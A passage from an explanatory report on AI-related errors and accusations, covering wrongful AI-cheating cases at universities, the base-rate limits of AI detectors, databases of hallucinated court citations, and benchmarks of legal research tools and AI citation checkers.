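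Yang lost in federal and state court. In October 2025 a federal judge held that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Yang complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the court noted that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months. Some of his other lawsuits were still open when Brown wrote.

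The process was much better than Adelphi's, but the evidence is harder to assess. Similarity to a chatbot's answer proves little when a question has a standard answer, because a well-prepared student would give the same answer. The panel's other reasons are more persuasive together than separately. "More likely than not" is a low standard for ending a doctoral student's university career, although it is the usual one.

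### Mass accusations in Australia

Australian Catholic University relied far more on software. It registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them over AI, according to NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI to Wrongly Accuse Students of Cheating*. A case could rest on a single AI-generated report, and the university left students to prove their innocence.

RNZ (2025), carrying a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes a nursing student named Madeleine who was on her final placement and applying for graduate jobs when her university accused her of cheating with AI. The university took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which may have kept her from getting job offers, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025).

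Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That share does not show how often the detector was wrong, because the university may have cleared some students who had cheated, for lack of proof, and punished others who had not cheated but could not produce their drafts. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

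### What a detector flag is worth

A plagiarism checker identifies the earlier text that a student copied, so anyone can compare the two. Steptoe points out that an AI detector provides no such text. It looks for patterns such as uniform sentence structure and produces a percentage. Steptoe treats the percentage as a likelihood, but Turnitin's is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. Newby's 100% therefore meant that the software had classed all the prose it assessed as AI-written, not that it was certainly right. A professor who reports such a score as proof overstates it. Readers can check a lawyer's overstatement against the decision itself, but they have no comparable source for checking the professor's.

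AI detectors vary widely in accuracy. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, could catch nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human texts. The open-source detector did much worse. Turnitin, which they did not test, reports a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it marks more than a fifth of the text as AI-written.

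Even a small error rate produces many wrong accusations when most students are honest. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, through a detector that catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It will flag 90 AI essays and 18 of the 900 human essays, so one in six flagged essays was written by a human. The table shows results for the same detector at different rates of AI writing.

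| Share of the 1,000 essays written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | about 20 | 52% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 30% | 270 | 14 | 5% |
| 50% | 450 | 10 | 2% |

With a wrong-flag rate of 0.5%, the share of wrong flags in the 10% row falls to about 5%. A better detector therefore helps a great deal, but the university still needs a rough estimate of how many students use AI before it can judge how likely a flag is to be wrong.

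In the 10% row, a flag is right five times in six, which is enough to meet a "more likely than not" standard. A panel that relied only on flags could apply that standard correctly to all 108 flagged students and still punish 18 innocent ones. The average also hides differences between students. A 2023 study that Steptoe cites found that detectors consistently misclassified writing by non-native speakers of English. Those detectors are now old, but suppose a current one wrongly flagged 20% of the essays that these students wrote themselves. If they submitted 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would flag 90 correctly and 180 wrongly, so two in three flags would be mistaken.

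AI writing may now be common enough to make most flags correct. Shukur (2026) reports in *More than half of Australian university students use AI* that more than half of Australian university assignments involve some form of AI, according to Turnitin data. But CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* warns that a high score may reflect AI use that the student declared. If AI wrote half of the 1,000 essays and half of those students had permission, about 235 of the 460 flags would fall on students who had broken no rule, even though nearly all the flags would correctly identify AI writing. An accusation based on a flag alone would therefore be wrong about half the time.

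The companies that sell detectors largely agree that a score alone is not enough to act against a student. Turnitin warned that its tool "may not always be accurate" and should not be the sole basis for such action. GPTZero's reports carry the line "these results should not be used to punish students", which Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025) quotes. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

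Some universities defend careful use of AI detectors. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* argues that critics often rely on evidence about poor free tools and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. A wrong score does much less harm if it only prompts a conversation. But the university does not show students the score or the highlighted text, so they cannot easily dispute either.

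### The ombudsman's decisions

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, published six decisions on AI in July 2025, five of them about alleged use by students.

| Evidence against the student | What the OIA criticised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detector report; comparison with the student's other essays | The university did not share some evidence or properly weigh the student's notes and plans | Complaint upheld; the university later cleared the student |
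| Turnitin flag, then an oral exam | The university relied on the oral exam alone and gave no fair chance to respond | Complaint upheld; fresh decision recommended |
| The student's admission of undeclared AI use in a dissertation | The OIA did not uphold the complaint | Mark of zero stood |
| Turnitin flag, then an oral exam and a panel | The panel misreported what the student had said | Complaint partly upheld; fresh decision recommended |
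| Turnitin flag and references that did not exist | The university did not show that it had considered the student's drafts and explanation | Settled; the university agreed to reconsider |

The misreported oral exam in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) is the clearest example of subtle distortion in an accusation. The university said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the full transcript shows that the student had described looking up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. Citing a real transcript for an admission it does not contain is equivalent to misstating an authority in a brief. The OIA found the error by reading the transcript, which the panel had also considered.

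Nonexistent references can be a sign of AI use, but people also mixed up references long before chatbots existed. In the Hingham case, invented books were good evidence of AI use because the edit history and RNH's own account supported that conclusion. In the OIA's settled case, the student said that the references were recording mistakes and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university treated the fake references as a strong sign of AI use without explaining why the student's evidence did not persuade it.

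The OIA's *Casework note* gives advice based on these decisions. The student should see all the evidence, including the detector report, before any meeting. Decision-makers should understand the software's limits and ask whether disability or a first language other than English could explain the writing style. An oral exam should allow for the time since the student did the work.

### Why reviewers defer, and where they stop

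American courts seldom replace a teacher's view of a student's work with their own. Lee (2022), in *Judicial Deference to Academic Decisions*, writes that most courts already deferred to colleges before the 1970s. The Supreme Court reinforced this practice in *Horowitz* (1978) and *Ewing* (1985) by requiring deference to academic judgments about students. *Ewing* protected decisions based on "genuine professional judgment". Judges reason that they lack the expertise to mark an essay or a clinical placement. They defer less when a university disciplines a student for misconduct, and hardly at all on whether it followed a fair procedure, because courts know at least as much about those questions as universities do.

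Richard Yurko, a critic whom Lee quotes, disputed the argument from expertise by pointing out that judges already decide what caused an industrial accident or whether two pieces of music are too similar. But Yurko was writing about professors who sued over discrimination, and most scholars have been more comfortable with judicial deference on students' grades.

The OIA draws a similar line, although a statute requires it to. Its *Guidance on the Rules* limits academic judgment to matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", such as marks and whether feedback is correct or adequate. The OIA can still examine bias, fair procedure, the facts of a complaint and how the university weighed the evidence. Deciding whether work contains plagiarism normally involves academic judgment, but that judgment must rest on evidence.

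An allegation of AI use can involve both academic judgment and a question of fact. An economist is well placed to say that an exam answer uses ideas from outside the course. Whether the student or a chatbot wrote the answer is a question of fact, and expertise in economics helps only a little in settling it. The Minnesota court nevertheless accepted the panel's trust in the graders' ability to spot AI writing. Reviewers would do better to defer to experts on what is unusual about an answer and examine more closely the inference that AI wrote it.

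### When the educator used the AI

The OIA's sixth decision, in July 2025, concerned an MBA student who complained that comments on a dissertation were too generic to be useful and produced a detector result indicating that AI had written part of them. The university denied this and said that detectors do not give conclusive results. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's own account. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The complaint about the quality of the feedback failed because it challenged academic judgment.

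The OIA treated the detector as weak evidence against a member of staff, just as it had when universities used one against students. But its guidance normally counts the correctness of feedback as academic judgment, to which it defers, even when the feedback contains a plain error of fact, such as wrongly saying that an essay ignores the opposing view. A university student with that complaint would do better to argue that the marker never read the essay, because that is a complaint about procedure.

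The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Ella Stapleton, a business student at Northeastern University in Boston, had asked for a refund of more than $8,000 in tuition fees for a course after finding an instruction to ChatGPT in her lecturer's notes. She also found distorted images and misspellings in other course materials. The syllabus restricted students' own use of AI. The university refused the refund, and the lecturer conceded that he should have looked at the materials more closely.

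The errors in Newfoundland and Labrador were more like those in court filings. In August 2025 the Canadian province published a long plan for modernising its schools, produced under the leadership of two education professors. The next month CBC, the public broadcaster, reported that at least 15 of the plan's citations were to works that do not exist. One was to a film invented as a sample reference for a university's style guide. Critics suspected AI, but the reporting did not prove that it was used. The plan recommended teaching students to use AI ethically. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible citation errors.

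The press reports on Northeastern and Newfoundland did not mention anyone being disciplined. Both disputes began with a conspicuous error, a stray instruction to a chatbot at Northeastern and a source that nobody could find in Newfoundland. Reporters would have been much less likely to cover lecture notes or a government plan that exaggerated the findings of a real study.

### No opponent to check the sources

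Accused students have as much reason to check the evidence against them as lawyers have to check an opponent's brief, but they often cannot see that evidence. In two of the five student cases, the OIA found that the university had not shared evidence it relied on. The university also gathers the evidence, judges it and hears the first appeal. Yang could cross-examine witnesses, but few students can. Newby succeeded only after his parents hired a lawyer.

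A court can fine a lawyer who cites an invented case, but when a university wrongly accuses a student, it is the student who faces delay and withheld results and may lose a job. Newby's remedy was a clean record. None of the accounts of these cases mentions a penalty for staff who made mistaken accusations.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because most decisions stay inside the institution. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI*, a rare exception, lists 14 cases in 2024/25, of which the college found 12 proven, with one expulsion. That total is far smaller than the thousands at Australian Catholic University, probably in part because the two institutions count different stages of the process. The University of East Anglia does not routinely record which of its misconduct cases involve AI, according to *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence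 and academic misconduct*, its reply to a freedom of information request.

Complaints to the ombudsman, the OIA, are a poor substitute for such records. The OIA received 4,234 complaints of all kinds in 2025, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*, but complaints about AI have not grown rapidly. The OIA suggests that students may not bother to complain when the penalty is light or the university treats a first offence as a chance to learn. If a student accepts a lower mark for something they did not do, there is no public record of the error, and the university has no reason to recheck the flag.

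## What the counts of court cases show

The rulings on false quotations and misdescribed cases show that judges sometimes punish subtler errors, but not how common those errors are. Several people have tried to find out by counting court decisions. The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. He started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

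### How a case gets into the database

Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags text. To qualify, a decision must discuss AI use more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material; an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and describes these as judgment calls.

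The person at fault may be a lawyer, an expert witness, a prosecutor, a judge or someone without a lawyer. An entry doesn't always mean a penalty, because some courts only issued a warning. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) therefore overstates slightly when it describes the database as a tally of courts "sanctioning people". Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

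Charlotin's error codes include "Fabricated", "False Quotes", "Misrepresented" and "Outdated Advice", and entries usually give a count for each. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. None of these codes is specific to overstatement or misleading omission.

### Is the number falling?

The database held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert. Of these, 1,390 are from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. But the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter has 117 so far. In April, Charlotin told OPB that the rate was still rising and that ten cases had recently come from ten courts in one day. Charlotin now attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert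 that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The real decline may be smaller than the 19% fall between the first and third quarters' totals, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions. On 17 May 2026 the database held 1,455 cases. It now has 944 from before 2026, so at least 511 of the cases it held in May were from 2026, or about 3.7 for each day of the year to that date. The same calculation for 1 July to 23 November gives 493 cases, or about 3.4 a day, which is about 9% lower. The fall would be larger if some of the 944 older decisions were not yet in the database in May.

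Courts also often rule months after a filing. In *Mata*, nearly four months passed between the brief and the sanctions order. A better tool released today would therefore take some time to affect the count.

Better tools may also reduce invented cases more than misdescriptions of real ones. The Texas Lawyer article on the decline, which Robert links to, raises the possibility that subtler errors are replacing fake citations.

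### The 933 misrepresented authorities

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reported in October that the database listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Judges therefore notice misdescribed authorities fairly often, at least in filings where they also suspect AI.

One entry can carry several codes, and many of those 933 matters also involved invented cases. Charlotin lists some cases for misrepresentation alone, but neither Demir nor Vaquill says how many. A smaller analysis, Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found that 91% of 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. The remaining 31 or so are a rough upper limit on the cases in that sample that involved misrepresentation alone, since some of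 them may have involved false quotations.

If the same 9% applied to Demir's 2,203 matters, about 200 would contain no invented authority. Misrepresentation alone could then account for at most about a fifth of the 933. The estimate is loose because it applies older American figures to a newer worldwide list. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that errors were shifting to real cases, which suggests the share may have grown since. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers cases up to mid-December 2025, also ranked fabricated citations first and listed misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent types.

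The figure of 933 may also be too low. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker developed from the database, which identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. Yet the only code in the database entry is for one fabricated case. If other entries also leave out misrepresentations that the court did not discuss, the codes will miss subtle errors even in briefs in the database.

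### Who appears in the counts

In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The bar's conduct rules do not bind people who represent themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how well those rules work. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

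A separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has a similar mix. It provisionally classifies 64 of its 100 entries as involving self-represented litigants and 18 as involving lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that an entry does not prove AI use or misconduct, and that the percentages do not show which group makes more errors.

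*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, is the most detailed study of the lawyers. Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's American data on 9 October 2025 and kept the cases involving lawyers or paralegals. After removing a duplicate and two cases that actually involved self-represented people, she had 114. She read the court orders to identify the lawyers, then looked up the size of their firms.

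Those cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, which together made up 90% of the total. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's side in 35. Another 15 cases, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one with four cases in 30 days.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34, Westlaw's tools in six and Claude in five. Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff.

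That describes the sample well but doesn't show that small firms are more careless. Most American law firms are small practices, so they would make up most of a count of firms even if every firm were equally careful. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a fake case before filing. ChatGPT could lead simply because so many people use it. Vaquill's newer data has the same gap, with a tool named in only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers.

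### Rival counts and a fake case on Westlaw

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected AI citations. UNC Law Library compared the number of decisions carrying these warnings in early June 2026 with Charlotin's American total.

| Source | Federal cases | State or territorial cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
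| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal figures are fairly close, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. State courts handle most American lawsuits, so all three counts probably miss many more state cases than federal ones. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* gives a separate count of 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

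UNC Law Library is more critical of how the research services displayed invented cases. When Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to the sanctions order in *Mata*, both services imported its full text and added links to the cases it cited, which led readers to other fakes. Within days they removed the text, added disclaimers and displayed the fake as an image. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

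The wording of the warnings affects which errors researchers can use them to count. Westlaw's notice refers to "unverified citations", which describes an invented case better than an exaggerated holding. When Westlaw changed that wording, an alert the UNC librarian had set up to track these decisions stopped working. Lexis plans to label each suspected error by type, including a "fictional holding" attributed to a real case. Those labels would help researchers count misstated authorities, though probably not overstated ones.

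### Why the counts favour fabrication

An error enters these counts only if someone notices it, the court writes about it and a researcher can find the decision. Invented cases are more likely to meet these conditions than real cases cited for the wrong point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that someone who skims a real case can miss that it was cited for the wrong point, because it may concern a related area of law.

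Charlotin's database also requires a link to AI. In 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, the field for the tool contains only "Implied" or "Unidentified". An invented case is itself good evidence of AI use, but an overstated holding is not, because lawyers also overstate holdings without AI. A brief whose only fault was an overstated holding would therefore rarely get into the database, even if the judge criticised it.

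These filters could make a less common error look more common. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 invented cases and 400 overstated holdings, and courts report half of the invented cases but only 2% of the overstatements. The count would then include 50 invented cases and eight overstatements. Invented cases would make up 86% of the recorded errors, although overstatements were four times as common in the briefs.

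### Why no error rate follows

To calculate an error rate, a researcher would also need to know how many filings people drafted with AI. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, and gets one in 41,000, or about 0.002%. The count includes only errors that someone caught, as the article acknowledges, and the 40 million include many lawsuits in which nobody used AI.

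Both problems make a large difference, and nobody knows what share of those lawsuits involved AI or what share of the affected ones courts reported. If people used AI in a tenth of those lawsuits, the rate would be about 0.024%. If courts also reported only one affected lawsuit in a hundred, it would be 2.4%, a thousand times LexBlog's figure.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much AI text reaches the courts. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study from MIT and the University of Southern California that found AI-generated text in one in five complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints from 2026 examined in Santa Clara County, California.

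These estimates depend heavily on AI detectors. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their estimate using filings from before ChatGPT and filings from Charlotin's database. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Complaints are also a poor guide to briefs, because complaints mainly set out facts and usually cite far fewer cases.

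Without a reliable total, growth in the counts is hard to interpret. AI use has probably increased, especially among people without lawyers. *Pro Se Automation*, the study The Decoder describes, found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Citation checking may have increased too. An ABA Journal article quoted by Currier reports that more judges are criticising opposing counsel in cases with AI errors, which gives lawyers another reason to check the other side's citations. Publicity could also bring more referrals to Charlotin, who gave four or five interviews a week in the database's first six months.

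Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require that AI-related sanctions be reported to the courts' administrative office. This would capture sanctions that researchers currently miss, but not errors that nobody noticed. Estimating those would require taking a random sample of filings and checking every cited case against the claim it is cited for.

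### Education has no comparable register

No public register of AI errors by teachers or universities seems to exist. The figures from Imperial College London and Australian Catholic University count accusations against students, so they don't measure how often staff send out inaccurate feedback or reports.

Academic publishing has an estimate of fabricated citations that does not depend on readers' complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors.

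The audit covered research papers, not handouts, feedback or misconduct reports. It checked only whether the cited works exist, so it could not detect overstatement.

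## Tests of AI tools and automatic citation checkers

Counts of court cases leave out errors that nobody noticed. In a controlled test, researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can measure how often an AI tool gets the law wrong and how many errors an automatic checker misses. The results go out of date quickly because companies keep replacing the models behind their products.

### Legal research products in 2024

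*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford study that the American Bar Association cited in Opinion 512, tested three products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. All three search legal documents before they answer. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put 202 legal questions to them, ranging from bar exam problems to the names of judges who wrote particular opinions. Twenty-two of the questions contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not pick only the ones that the products got wrong.

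LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of test questions and Lexis+ AI on 17%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one in six and gave incomplete answers to another 62%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or "misgrounded". A misgrounded answer states the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. Their example is a statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning.

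This category excludes some misstated authority. The researchers checked sources only for answers that were otherwise correct, so they marked an answer "incorrect" if it reversed a real case's holding. The headline rates combine both kinds of error with invented sources.

Magesh and colleagues give many examples of real sources that the tools misdescribed. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land without mentioning that it had been struck down, and cited the decision that struck it down. The cited case was real in both examples, and LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them.

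The study counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's tool had more chances to make one. The hallucination rates therefore do not show how often an individual sentence was wrong. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the rates now, because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

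### A newer test of the same companies

Westlaw and LexisNexis also did poorly in a test published in March 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to test the tools they sell for comparing different states' laws. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% that answering "yes" every time would have scored.

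Westlaw's tool answered "yes" too often. Asked whether a state could recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it wrongly said yes for 20 states, often by misreading statutes about child support or other debts. Those are misstated authorities, because the statutes are real but do not allow the recovery. Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and mostly left laws out, finding only 29% of the provisions in the answer key. It also changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

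The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the researchers had helped to build a rival tool, which scored 83%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to shorten the background they gave it. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, also missed some laws. These accounted for 135 of the rival tool's 181 apparent false positives, and correcting for them raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores. But when they checked 47 of Westlaw's apparent false positives, only five were correct answers, so a full correction would probably not have raised its score much.

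These results cannot show whether the products have improved since 2024, because yes-or-no questions about statutes are a different task from open research questions. Lawyers still have reason to check these tools' output. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Invented citations in eight versions of ChatGPT

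General chatbots invent cases much less often than they did in 2023, but the improvement has not been steady. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI errors. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the citation combined one case's name with another's volume and page.

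The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. In practice errors may cluster, in which case fewer briefs would contain invented citations, but those briefs would each contain more of them.

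Newer models also cite more cases per document, so checking takes more work. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases that other decisions had cited hundreds of times, while later models cited more obscure ones. Obscurity alone doesn't explain the rise in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases, yet one of them had the lowest error rate.

GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. The test also counted only invented or mismatched citations, so a model could score zero and still misdescribe every case it cited.

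### Choosing a holding when none fits

When a lawyer asks for authority on a point that no court has accepted, the right answer is that there is none, but models have trouble giving that answer. Demir tested this with 5,314 excerpts from court opinions, the test set of the CaseHOLD dataset. Each excerpt cites a case but leaves its holding blank, and the model must choose the right holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option to every excerpt, that none of the holdings fit, and in 1,670 excerpts replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

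Six generative models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered excerpts. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did worst. All six were small or cheap models, and those with adjustable reasoning ran on the lowest nonzero setting, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest models available in October 2026 would perform. On the other hand, the test explicitly offered "none of these" as a choice, and a lawyer's request to a chatbot usually doesn't include that option.

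Demir also tested adding a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if the decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all excerpts. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person would have to check an excerpt even though the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided, which is worthwhile when a wrong citation can lead to a sanction.

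### A benchmark for citation checkers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find errors in a finished draft. Their benchmark contains 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 of these from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case held, which the researchers checked against Westlaw.

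The August 2025 version of GPT-5 had the highest recall of the checkers, meaning it flagged the largest share of the planted errors. It could search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and keep notes, with a limit of 30 steps per text.

| Error type | How the researchers produced it | Level of error | GPT-5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Changed the volume, page or name of the law report | Fabricated authority | 100% |
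| Mismatched case name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | Fabricated authority | 100% |
| Misquote | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | False quotation | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered the holding, or used a wrong AI-written one | Misstated authority, sometimes overstated | 83.2% |
| Wrong page reference | Changed the page number within the right case | None of the five | 52.8% |

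Some of the altered holdings are overstatements. One brief said that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory dismissal, and the altered version replaced "these rules" with "any private policies." Liu and colleagues do not report separately how many overstatements the checkers caught.

GPT-5's overall recall was 84.4%, but recall ignores false alarms, and a checker that flagged every sentence would score 100%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors. The F1 score combines the two measures:

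F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives its precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

Liu and colleagues also report that 40.8% of GPT-5's flags were correct, so about six in ten were false alarms. Each flag marks a piece of text, such as a citation or a quotation, and counts as correct if that text contains the planted error or is part of it.

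Claude Code, a coding assistant running the newer Opus 4.8 model, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors, including about a third of the misrepresented holdings. The last three rows of the table follow from its recall and precision figures.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors found, out of 100 | 84 | 63 |
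| Errors missed | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms | about 122 | about 20 |

Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but the better choice depends on how a lawyer will use the tool. Someone about to file a brief might prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, while a missed error can lose the case. A law clerk screening dozens of briefs might not have time for so many false alarms.

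Precision would probably be lower in ordinary work, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, a far higher share than in a careful lawyer's brief. If a brief had 50 citations, two of them wrong, and each checker raised false alarms on sound citations at its benchmark rate, GPT-5 would raise about 19 false alarms and find one or two of the errors. Claude Code would raise about three and find one error, or perhaps both.

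Many false alarms arose because CourtListener does not contain every case. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could settle most of these false alarms quickly, but a person without a lawyer might delete a genuine citation. Page references were also hard to check because many free copies of opinions lack the official page numbers.

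The length of real briefs is another problem. The excerpts contained a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on nearly 30% of the excerpts, sometimes by repeating searches. The longest brief that the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

The checker also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, a use nobody had planned. One brief quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when the actual words were "so abstract and sweeping".

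### Checking whether the page supports the claim

Better access to court opinions would solve only part of the problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation named no page, and asked whether it supported the claim. The test covered 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs.

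When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. They detected 74% to 93% of replacements taken from elsewhere in the same opinion, which therefore dealt with related law. Errors were hardest to detect when the case was right but the page was wrong. The models caught 37% to 61% of these in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

A wrong page number is a minor error by itself, since the case still supports the claim. But to catch it, a model must recognise that a passage on the right subject does not support the specific point. It needs the same skill to catch a misstated authority.

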